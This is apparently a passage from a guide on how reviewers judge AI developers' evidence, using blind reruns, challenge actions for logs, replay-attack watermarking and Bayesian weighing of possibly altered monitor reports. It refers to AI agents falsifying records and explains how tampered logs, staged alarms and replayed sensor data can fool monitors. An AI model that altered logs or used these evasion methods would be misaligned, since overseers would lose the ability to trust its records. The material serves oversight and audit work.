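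A blind test also has to include cases that a dishonest analyst would get wrong. Suppose a chemist skips one test in ten and reports the untested powder as cocaine. If the laboratory slips in 20 harmless white powders, it has an 88% chance of catching at least one false report, but it would catch none with 20 packets of real cocaine. For an analyst like Woods, the useful test would be a batch with a deliberately contaminated blank.

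The centre now runs blind tests in six disciplines. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* argues that the results will eventually provide an error rate for each discipline as the centre's analysts practise it. Such programmes remain rare. They take money and staff time, and the test cases must be realistic enough that analysts seldom recognise them.

### Reruns chosen by the reviewer

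An AI reviewer can use blind retesting to check a developer's reported results. The developer first submits its full list of tasks and scores. The reviewer then picks a random sample of the tasks and runs them again, ideally on the reviewer's own computers. If the developer knew the sample before submitting its scores, it would need to get only those scores right.

Most AI systems do not behave identically each time, so a genuine rerun will differ from the original. Suppose a developer reports that an agent did something harmful in 2% of its runs. In 100 reruns, a reviewer should expect about two harmful ones. Four or more would occur by chance 14% of the time, so that result would not be suspicious. Ten or more would occur by chance only about once in 29,000 times, which would suggest that the reported figure was wrong or the two set-ups differed. If the reviewer instead reran 100 tasks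 whose scores usually vary and every score matched the original, the reviewer should check whether the system had run the tasks again or retrieved its old answers.

The reviewer can make the check blind by mixing the chosen tasks with ordinary work and sending them through a normal customer account. This prevents the developer from giving the reviewer a better-behaved version of the model, but the model may still recognise a test. Real tasks from past customers, with private details removed, are harder to recognise as tests than invented ones.

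The reviewer can also test a developer's monitoring team blind by planting known problems among the transcripts the team reads. Someone at the company has to know about the test, as Houston's quality staff do, but that person should not work with the monitoring team.

Reruns often fail for lack of access. The reviewer needs the exact version of the model, its settings and its tools, and the outside websites it used may have changed. The developer may also have deactivated the model, as OpenAI did with the main one in the July attack. A long run may take days of computing time, in which case a reviewer can restart it from a saved point shortly before the disputed action, if the developer has kept one. If the incident harmed outsiders, the rerun must take place in isolation, which may change how the agent behaves.

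### Detecting replayed sensor readings

Engineers who run power stations and factories face a more extreme version of the problem, because their instruments may be showing old readings. In a replay attack, an intruder records a machine's sensors while everything is normal, then plays the recording to the operators while damaging the machine. Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, used this method to hide the damage.

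The recording is authentic sensor data with the right amount of random variation, so statistical tests for invented figures would not flag it. A typical fault detector predicts each reading from a model of the machine and raises an alarm if the errors become too large. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli showed in *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* (2009) that the replay causes larger errors in some systems, but that in others the detector soon raises alarms no more often than it does when nothing is wrong.

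Their solution is to add a small, secret random signal to the commands that control the machine. The signal affects the machine, so its effects appear in live sensor readings. A recording contains the effects of an older signal, which does not match the current one.

A simplified version of the test shows how this works. Every minute, a controller secretly tosses a coin and makes a heater slightly warmer or slightly cooler than it otherwise would. Call the signal s, with a value of +1 for warmer and −1 for cooler. The controller predicts what the thermometer would read without the signal, subtracts this prediction from the actual reading, and multiplies the difference by s. It then averages the results over n minutes:

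score = (1/n) Σ s × (reading − predicted reading)

Suppose the signal moves a live reading by 0.1 degrees and other random variation has a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees, so the effect is too small to detect in a single reading. If the readings are live, the thermometer tends to read high when s is +1 and low when s is −1, so the score should be about 0.1. If they are a recording, they are unrelated to today's coin tosses, so the score should be about 0. With a dividing line at 0.05, the test is wrong about 5% of the time after 100 minutes, whether the readings are live or replayed, and less than 0.1% of the time after 400 minutes.

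The signal makes the machine run slightly worse all the time, because the controller keeps pushing it away from its best setting. Mo and Sinopoli showed that this loss of performance rises in proportion to the variance of the signal. Doubling the size of the signal therefore quadruples the loss, but the test then needs only about a quarter as many readings.

The signal must stay secret because an intruder who can read it and has a good model of the machine can add the expected response to the recording, making the score look normal. The method also depends on a physical connection between command and sensor that the intruder cannot easily imitate.

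### Challenges for logs and agents

A reviewer can test an AI company's record-keeping in a similar way. At random times, the reviewer performs harmless actions through a test account and keeps a private list of them. Later, the reviewer requests the log and checks that it includes every action. If the logging system silently loses 10% of events, 30 such actions have a 96% chance of revealing the problem.

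Someone who tampers with a log will remove only the few entries that look bad, so a reviewer's routine test actions would all remain in it. Some test actions should therefore resemble what a dishonest subject would want to hide, such as an attempt to open a forbidden file that the reviewer has created for the purpose. The developer must agree to this in advance, but the agreement should cover a period of months without naming dates. The agent and the staff who keep the logs should not know which actions are the reviewer's.

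A reviewer can also make a rerun harder to prepare by adding a random number to the task at the last moment. The developer then cannot pass off an old transcript as new, because a transcript containing the number must date from after the reviewer issued it. But the developer could still run the task several times and submit the best attempt, or the agent could write false entries during the run. A short deadline limits the number of attempts. To check for false entries, the reviewer needs a record that the agent cannot access, such as the network traffic of the computer it runs on.

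In a live system, a test alarm may wake a security team at night, and a test payment or medical request could affect a real person. In some systems, the reviewer will therefore have to test a separate copy, which shows only that the copy's logs are accurate. Tests also can't check logs made before they began, so the reviewer has to set them up before an incident. For earlier events, the reviewer must depend on whatever records other companies have kept.

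## Deciding how far to discount the evidence

Once a reviewer has the subject's file and any available outside evidence, they must decide how much weight to give each. An invented incident illustrates the full calculation.

An insurer uses an AI agent to handle claims and forbids it to open customers' full medical histories, which a hospital group stores. A customer complains that the agent seems to have read her history one night in October. The insurer runs twelve monitors, programs that each watch for a different sign of forbidden access, and all twelve reported no violation that night. The monitors all store their reports on the same server.

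### Twelve clean reports

Before opening the reports, the reviewer thinks there is a 70% chance that no violation took place, a 27% chance of a violation with intact records, and a 3% chance of a violation with shaped records, meaning that the agent or an employee altered the reports on the server. An honest monitor raises a false alarm on 5% of nights without a violation and misses 40% of violations, and the monitors make these errors independently. Shaped records always look clean. We assume for simplicity that nobody shapes the records unless there was a violation.

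| Situation | Prior | Probability of twelve clean reports | Prior × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violation | 0.70 | 0.95¹² = 0.540 | 0.378 |
| Violation, records intact | 0.27 | 0.40¹² = 0.000017 | 0.000005 |
| Violation, records shaped | 0.03 | 1 | 0.030 |

The two violation rows add up to 0.030 out of a total of 0.408, so the chance of a violation is 7.3%, down from 30% before the reports. The reports still favour the insurer, but far less than they would without the possibility of shaping. A reviewer who ruled out shaping would put the chance of a violation at about one in 75,000. Allowing for shaping reduces the twelve reports' combined likelihood ratio from about 32,000 to 5.4. One honest monitor's clean report has a ratio of 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, so the twelve together are slightly weaker evidence than clean reports from two honest monitors.

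Suppose eleven monitors reported no violation and one raised an alarm. Properly working monitors would produce exactly one alarm on 34% of nights without a violation. A real violation would produce about seven alarms if the records were intact and none if they were shaped, so the chance of a violation is only about 0.03%. As with the dissenting witness at the line-up, the single alarm helps the subject because it rules out the hidden failure.

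The 7.3% risk has two sources. Clean reports cannot rule out shaping, so the risk would still be 4.1% if honest monitors never raised false alarms and an innocent insurer could expect all twelve reports to be clean. The remaining 3.2 percentage points arise because honest monitors would usually have a fair chance of producing at least one false alarm.

### An alarm that somebody may have staged

The single alarm is reassuring only if whoever shapes the records always makes them look perfect. If the shaper instead stages one harmless alarm half the time, twelve clean reports leave a 3.8% chance of a violation, and eleven clean reports with one alarm leave 5.9%. The record with the alarm is then more worrying, because honest monitors produce a single alarm less often than they produce none, while the shaper produces both equally often.

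Economic models suggest that a clever shaper of evidence would do something like this. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) considers a sender who can leave out data without the receiver knowing how much there was. The sender's best strategy is roughly to claim that things are better than they are and to disclose data that look as they would if the claim were true. In *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a sender can cut off a series of good and bad signals at one end, and sometimes discloses a selection that does not look like the most flattering one available.

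If the shaper in the insurer's case copied the honest pattern exactly, with no alarms 54% of the time, one alarm 34% of the time and so on, the risk would be about 4.1% after either result. The reviewer then couldn't use the number of alarms to judge whether somebody had shaped the records.

Ordinary-looking flaws are also easy to add to other kinds of evidence. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, made 1,200 synthetic versions of real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes. They had a language model describe each original, including imperfections such as poor lighting and background clutter, so that image generators could reproduce them. When 136 people without forensic training judged a mix of real and synthetic photographs, they mistook 34.6% of the synthetic ones for real ones.

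A flaw should therefore reassure a reviewer only to the extent that it would be unlikely to appear in staged evidence. A false alarm about a mistyped password offers little reassurance because it does the insurer no harm. An alarm is much harder to explain as staging if it leads the reviewer to an unrelated privacy breach that the insurer then has to report.

### Adding an outside check

Returning to the simpler case, in which shaped records always look clean, the reviewer asks the hospital group for its own log of who opened the customer's history. The log shows no access from the insurer. If there was no violation, the log would be clean 95% of the time. If there was one, it would still be clean 20% of the time, because some requests go through a shared account. Twelve clean reports gave odds of a violation of 0.079 to 1, so the new odds are:

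0.079 × 0.20/0.95 = 0.017

The risk falls from 7.3% to about 1.6%. If the log had shown access, the risk would have risen to 56%. By contrast, twelve more clean reports from the insurer's own server would have raised it to 12.8%, because shaped records would pass the extra monitors too. This assumes that nobody could alter both sets of records.

All these results depend heavily on the 3% prior for shaped records. The table varies that prior while keeping the total prior for a violation at 30%.

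| Prior for a violation with shaped records | Risk after twelve clean reports | Risk after a clean outside check as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| 3% | 7.3% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 21% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 35% | 10% |

In the last row, twelve clean reports make a violation more likely than it was at the start. This happens once the prior for shaped records exceeds about 16%, which means they account for slightly more than half of all violations.

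Nobody can measure this prior precisely, but a reviewer can estimate it roughly from who was able to write to the server, what they stood to gain, and how often earlier reviews of similar systems found altered records. In the July attack, 7% of transcripts had falsified records, but that rate is a poor guide to an insurer's claims desk because those agents had an unusual motive to tamper. Reviewers who disagree about the prior should check whether their decision changes across the range of their estimates.

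The decision also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) points out that accuracy scores often weight all errors equally, although their consequences differ. Suppose asking the hospital counts as a loss of one unit and missing a violation as a loss of 50. The check catches 80% of violations, so at a risk of 7.3% it prevents an average loss of 0.073 × 0.80 × 50, or about 2.9 units, which is well above the one unit lost by asking. After a clean answer, a second check of the same quality would prevent a loss of only about 0.7 units, so it would not be worthwhile. Including the work of following up false alarms would make it even less so.

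Reviewers need much stronger evidence to make an accusation than to check further. A reviewer who accused every insurer with twelve clean reports would be wrong in 93% of cases.

### Whether any record could clear the subject

An insurer in this position might object that no result would clear it. If many monitors raise alarms, the reviewer concludes that there was a violation, and if none do, the reviewer suspects that somebody altered the records. Suspicion that grows whatever the evidence shows would indeed be worthless.

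*Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an essay on probability by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631 to illustrate the problem. The court took a bad life as proof that the accused woman was guilty, and took a good life as proof too, on the grounds that witches try to appear virtuous. It also counted both fear and calm in prison as proof.

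Probability theory does not allow this. If H is a claim and E is a possible piece of evidence, then:

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

The prior is therefore the average of the reviewer's possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, which statisticians call the law of total expectation. If E would raise the probability of the claim, the absence of E must lower it. The changes can differ in size, since a likely small increase can balance an unlikely large decrease.

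The insurer's case obeys the rule. This table uses the original figures, without staged alarms.

| Number of alarms | Chance of this result beforehand | Chance of a violation afterwards | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 7.3% | 3.0 points |
| One | 23.9% | 0.03% | Under 0.1 |
| Two | 7.0% | 1.0% | 0.1 |
| Three | 1.5% | 22% | 0.3 |
| Four or more | 26.7% | 99.4% | 26.6 |

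The contributions add up to 30%, the prior probability of a violation. One or two alarms nearly rule out a violation by the insurer, and even if every alarm goes off, the probability of a violation falls below 30%.

A clean sweep does raise the chance that somebody shaped the records, from 3% to 7.3%, while lowering the chance of a violation from 30% to 7.3%. Both can happen because these are different claims. The same distinction qualifies Yudkowsky's argument that anyone who treated a lack of sabotage as evidence of a Japanese-American fifth column (a group secretly helping the enemy) would have to treat sabotage as evidence against one. His argument holds for whether any fifth column existed, which a lack of sabotage makes less likely, but that same lack could make a well-hidden group more likely relative to a careless one. A reviewer who says that clean records are suspicious should therefore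 specify which claim the records support.

The insurer's objection is stronger when a shaper may stage alarms, because a clean sweep and a single alarm then both raise the chance of shaping above 3%, to 3.8% and 5.9% respectively. The rule still holds, since two or more alarms would rule out shaping under those assumptions. But an honest insurer would get that many on only about 12% of nights, so the monitors' results usually can't clear it of shaping. In fairness, the reviewer should identify other evidence that could, such as the hospital's log, and try to obtain it.

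A reviewer can easily break the rule without noticing, because they see only one result and can always think of a reason why it looks bad. Yudkowsky says this is why scientists write down their predictions before an experiment. Here the reviewer could write, before opening the reports, that honest monitors on a night without a violation should produce no alarms 54% of the time, one alarm 34%, two 10%, and more than two only 2%. The note should also describe what shaped records might look like and which results would lower the reviewer's suspicion. The reviewer should keep the note private until the records arrive, so that nobody can copy the expected pattern. A trusted timestamp can later prove that the note came first.

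### Dismissing real evidence as fake

Reviewers can go wrong by discarding genuine evidence as well as by believing shaped records, and people with something to hide may encourage them to discard it. Once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can dismiss a real recording as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend.

*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which concerns the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who responds to a video of an unlawful order by claiming that the audio was cloned. It notes that such a claim can be useful in the proceedings even if the judges never accept it. According to the University of Colorado Boulder (2025), Tesla's lawyers tried unsuccessfully to dismiss a video as a deepfake in a 2023 lawsuit over a fatal crash. Starling Lab reports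 that US courts have so far been unimpressed by unsupported claims of this kind.

The AI equivalent would be a developer disowning a damaging transcript by saying the agent may have made it up. After the July attack this is not absurd, but guilty and innocent developers could both say it, so the claim alone has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A reviewer should ask which record is supposedly false, who or what could have written it, and when. Draft Rule 901(c) makes a similar demand of anyone who calls an item a deepfake. Reviewers who suspect shaping should meet the same standard.

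### Experiments on the liar's dividend

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between 2021 and 2022 to test whether false denials work. Participants read or watched a real report of a former politician making an offensive or embarrassing remark. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician called the report false. In one version the politician stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and in another the politician rallied supporters against opponents.

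After written reports, the false denials raised support for the politician by an average of 0.17 standard deviations in the first version and 0.21 in the second, compared with no reply. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. After videos, there was no significant gain in three of four comparisons; the exception was a reply that attacked opponents, tested just after the 2022 elections.

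In most of the experiments, the denials did not significantly change whether people believed the reports. The last one asked more directly whether the politician had really made the remark, and the share who believed it fell from 44% to 35% or 36%. Claiming misinformation did not work significantly better than a plain denial, so part of the dividend may come simply from denying the report. In one experiment, a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim removed the gain, although that gain was already small.

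A later experiment suggests that genuine video has become easier to deny. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 German speakers, mostly students, a genuine video of an American politician slurring a speech, with a claim that the politician was drunk. Half then read a reply falsely calling the video a deepfake, and half read an apology. The experiment used two politicians, who scored 4.4 and 4.1 for leadership on a seven-point scale when they lied and about 3.0 each when they apologised. People who read the lie were also more inclined to think someone had manipulated the video.

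This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of lying, because an apology confirms both that the video is real and that the politician misbehaved. Schiff and colleagues compared lying about a video with saying nothing, which is a better test of the lie's effect. In the later experiment, greater doubt about the video accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership scores. The data date from early 2024, though, and people may have become more willing to doubt videos since 2022.

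None of these participants were trained reviewers, but the results are relevant because false denials worked best against text evidence, which includes logs and transcripts. Allegiance may matter too. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) found that people often mistook authentic scandal videos of politicians from their own party for deepfakes. A reviewer who admires a developer could be similarly quick to decide that a damaging log is false.

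General warnings are a poor remedy. In the three experiments in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, people watched a deepfake of someone confessing. Telling them beforehand that deepfakes exist made them no more likely to think this video was fake, but it did lead them to judge the person less guilty. So a general warning can have more effect than Heuer expected, but may not help people tell which evidence is false. A specific warning that the video was fake convinced more people that it was, but the confession still influenced even those who believed the warning.

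Inspection by eye is not much better. In the study by Tan and colleagues, people judged 35.8% of the real photographs fake, including 51.3% of the real receipts. They called synthetic photographs fake only 1.8 times as often as real ones. Looking for longer didn't seem to help, since the slowest fifth of answers were right 61% of the time and the fastest fifth 72%. In *Synthetic Realities*, by Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), 87 people judged short silent clips. The participants recognised real footage only 64% of the time, and only 48% of the time when it showed natural scenery.

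The four AI models that Tan and colleagues tested made the opposite mistake. They never called a real photograph synthetic, but on average they detected only 5.9% of the images from the hardest generator. A model like this provides strong evidence when it calls an image synthetic but almost none when it calls one real, at least if the image could have come from such a generator.

### How signatures change a denial

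Digital signatures can make it harder to deny a signed recording but easier to deny an unsigned one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a probability, which helps show this effect. Suppose that 5 of every 100 damaging recordings are fake and none are signed. Someone caught in a genuine one can point to a 5% chance that it is fake. If 90% of the 95 genuine recordings then get a signature that fakes cannot get, 9.5 genuine recordings and 5 fakes remain unsigned, so an unsigned recording now has a 34% chance of being fake.

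This shift is fair to a developer that could easily have signed its own logs, but less fair to a witness with an ordinary phone. In a talk summarised by Starling Lab, the legal scholar Pfefferkorn warns that cameras with built-in provenance records can cost $9,000, so others may stop believing genuine evidence from people who cannot afford one. Before counting a missing signature against a source, a reviewer should therefore ask whether the source could reasonably have provided one.

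### What to put in the written finding

The review should explain how the reviewer reached the decision and what might overturn it. For the insurer, the finding might look like this.

| Entry | What the reviewer records |
|---|---|
| Anomaly | All twelve monitors reported no violation. Honest monitors would do this on 54% of nights without one. |
| Innocent explanations tried | The monitors were running that night, and no shared data feed had failed. The agent handled a normal number of claims. |
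| The insurer's response | A software update in September cut false alarms from 5% to 1%. The insurer has supplied the update notes but no test results. |
| Weight given | The twelve reports count as about two honest monitors. With the hospital's log, the chance of a violation is 1.6%, or between 0.6% and 5.3% if the prior for shaped records is between 1% and 10%. |
| What would change it | Test results for the update, proof that the agent could or could not write to the server, or any sign that the hospital's log was incomplete. |

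The first entry should give the honest rate as well as the anomaly. Without the 54%, a reader could take "all twelve monitors were clean" as an accusation, when it describes an ordinary night. The reviewer should also include explanations that failed, so that a later investigator can judge whether the tests were adequate and need not repeat them.

The insurer can answer properly only if it sees the comparison and has time to respond, as immigration judges must allow when two statements match. Its answer may change the figures. If test results confirm the lower false-alarm rate, honest monitors would all give clean reports on 89% of nights without a violation. The risk after the twelve reports would then fall from 7.3% to 4.6%. With the hospital's log included, it would fall from 1.6% to 1.0%.

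Reviewers should give the weight they assign to the evidence as a number or a range, with the assumptions behind it, because two readers may understand "treated with caution" very differently. In their finding, they should also state the chance that somebody altered the reports, and keep it separate from any view on who did it.

In the last entry, the reviewer commits to reopening the question if certain evidence appears. If the hospital later finds that its log missed half of that night's requests, the chance that a violation would have left the log clean would rise from 20% to about 60%. The likelihood ratio of the outside check would fall from 4.75 to about 1.6, and the risk would rise from 1.6% to about 4.8%. Anyone with the written finding could make that correction without repeating the review.
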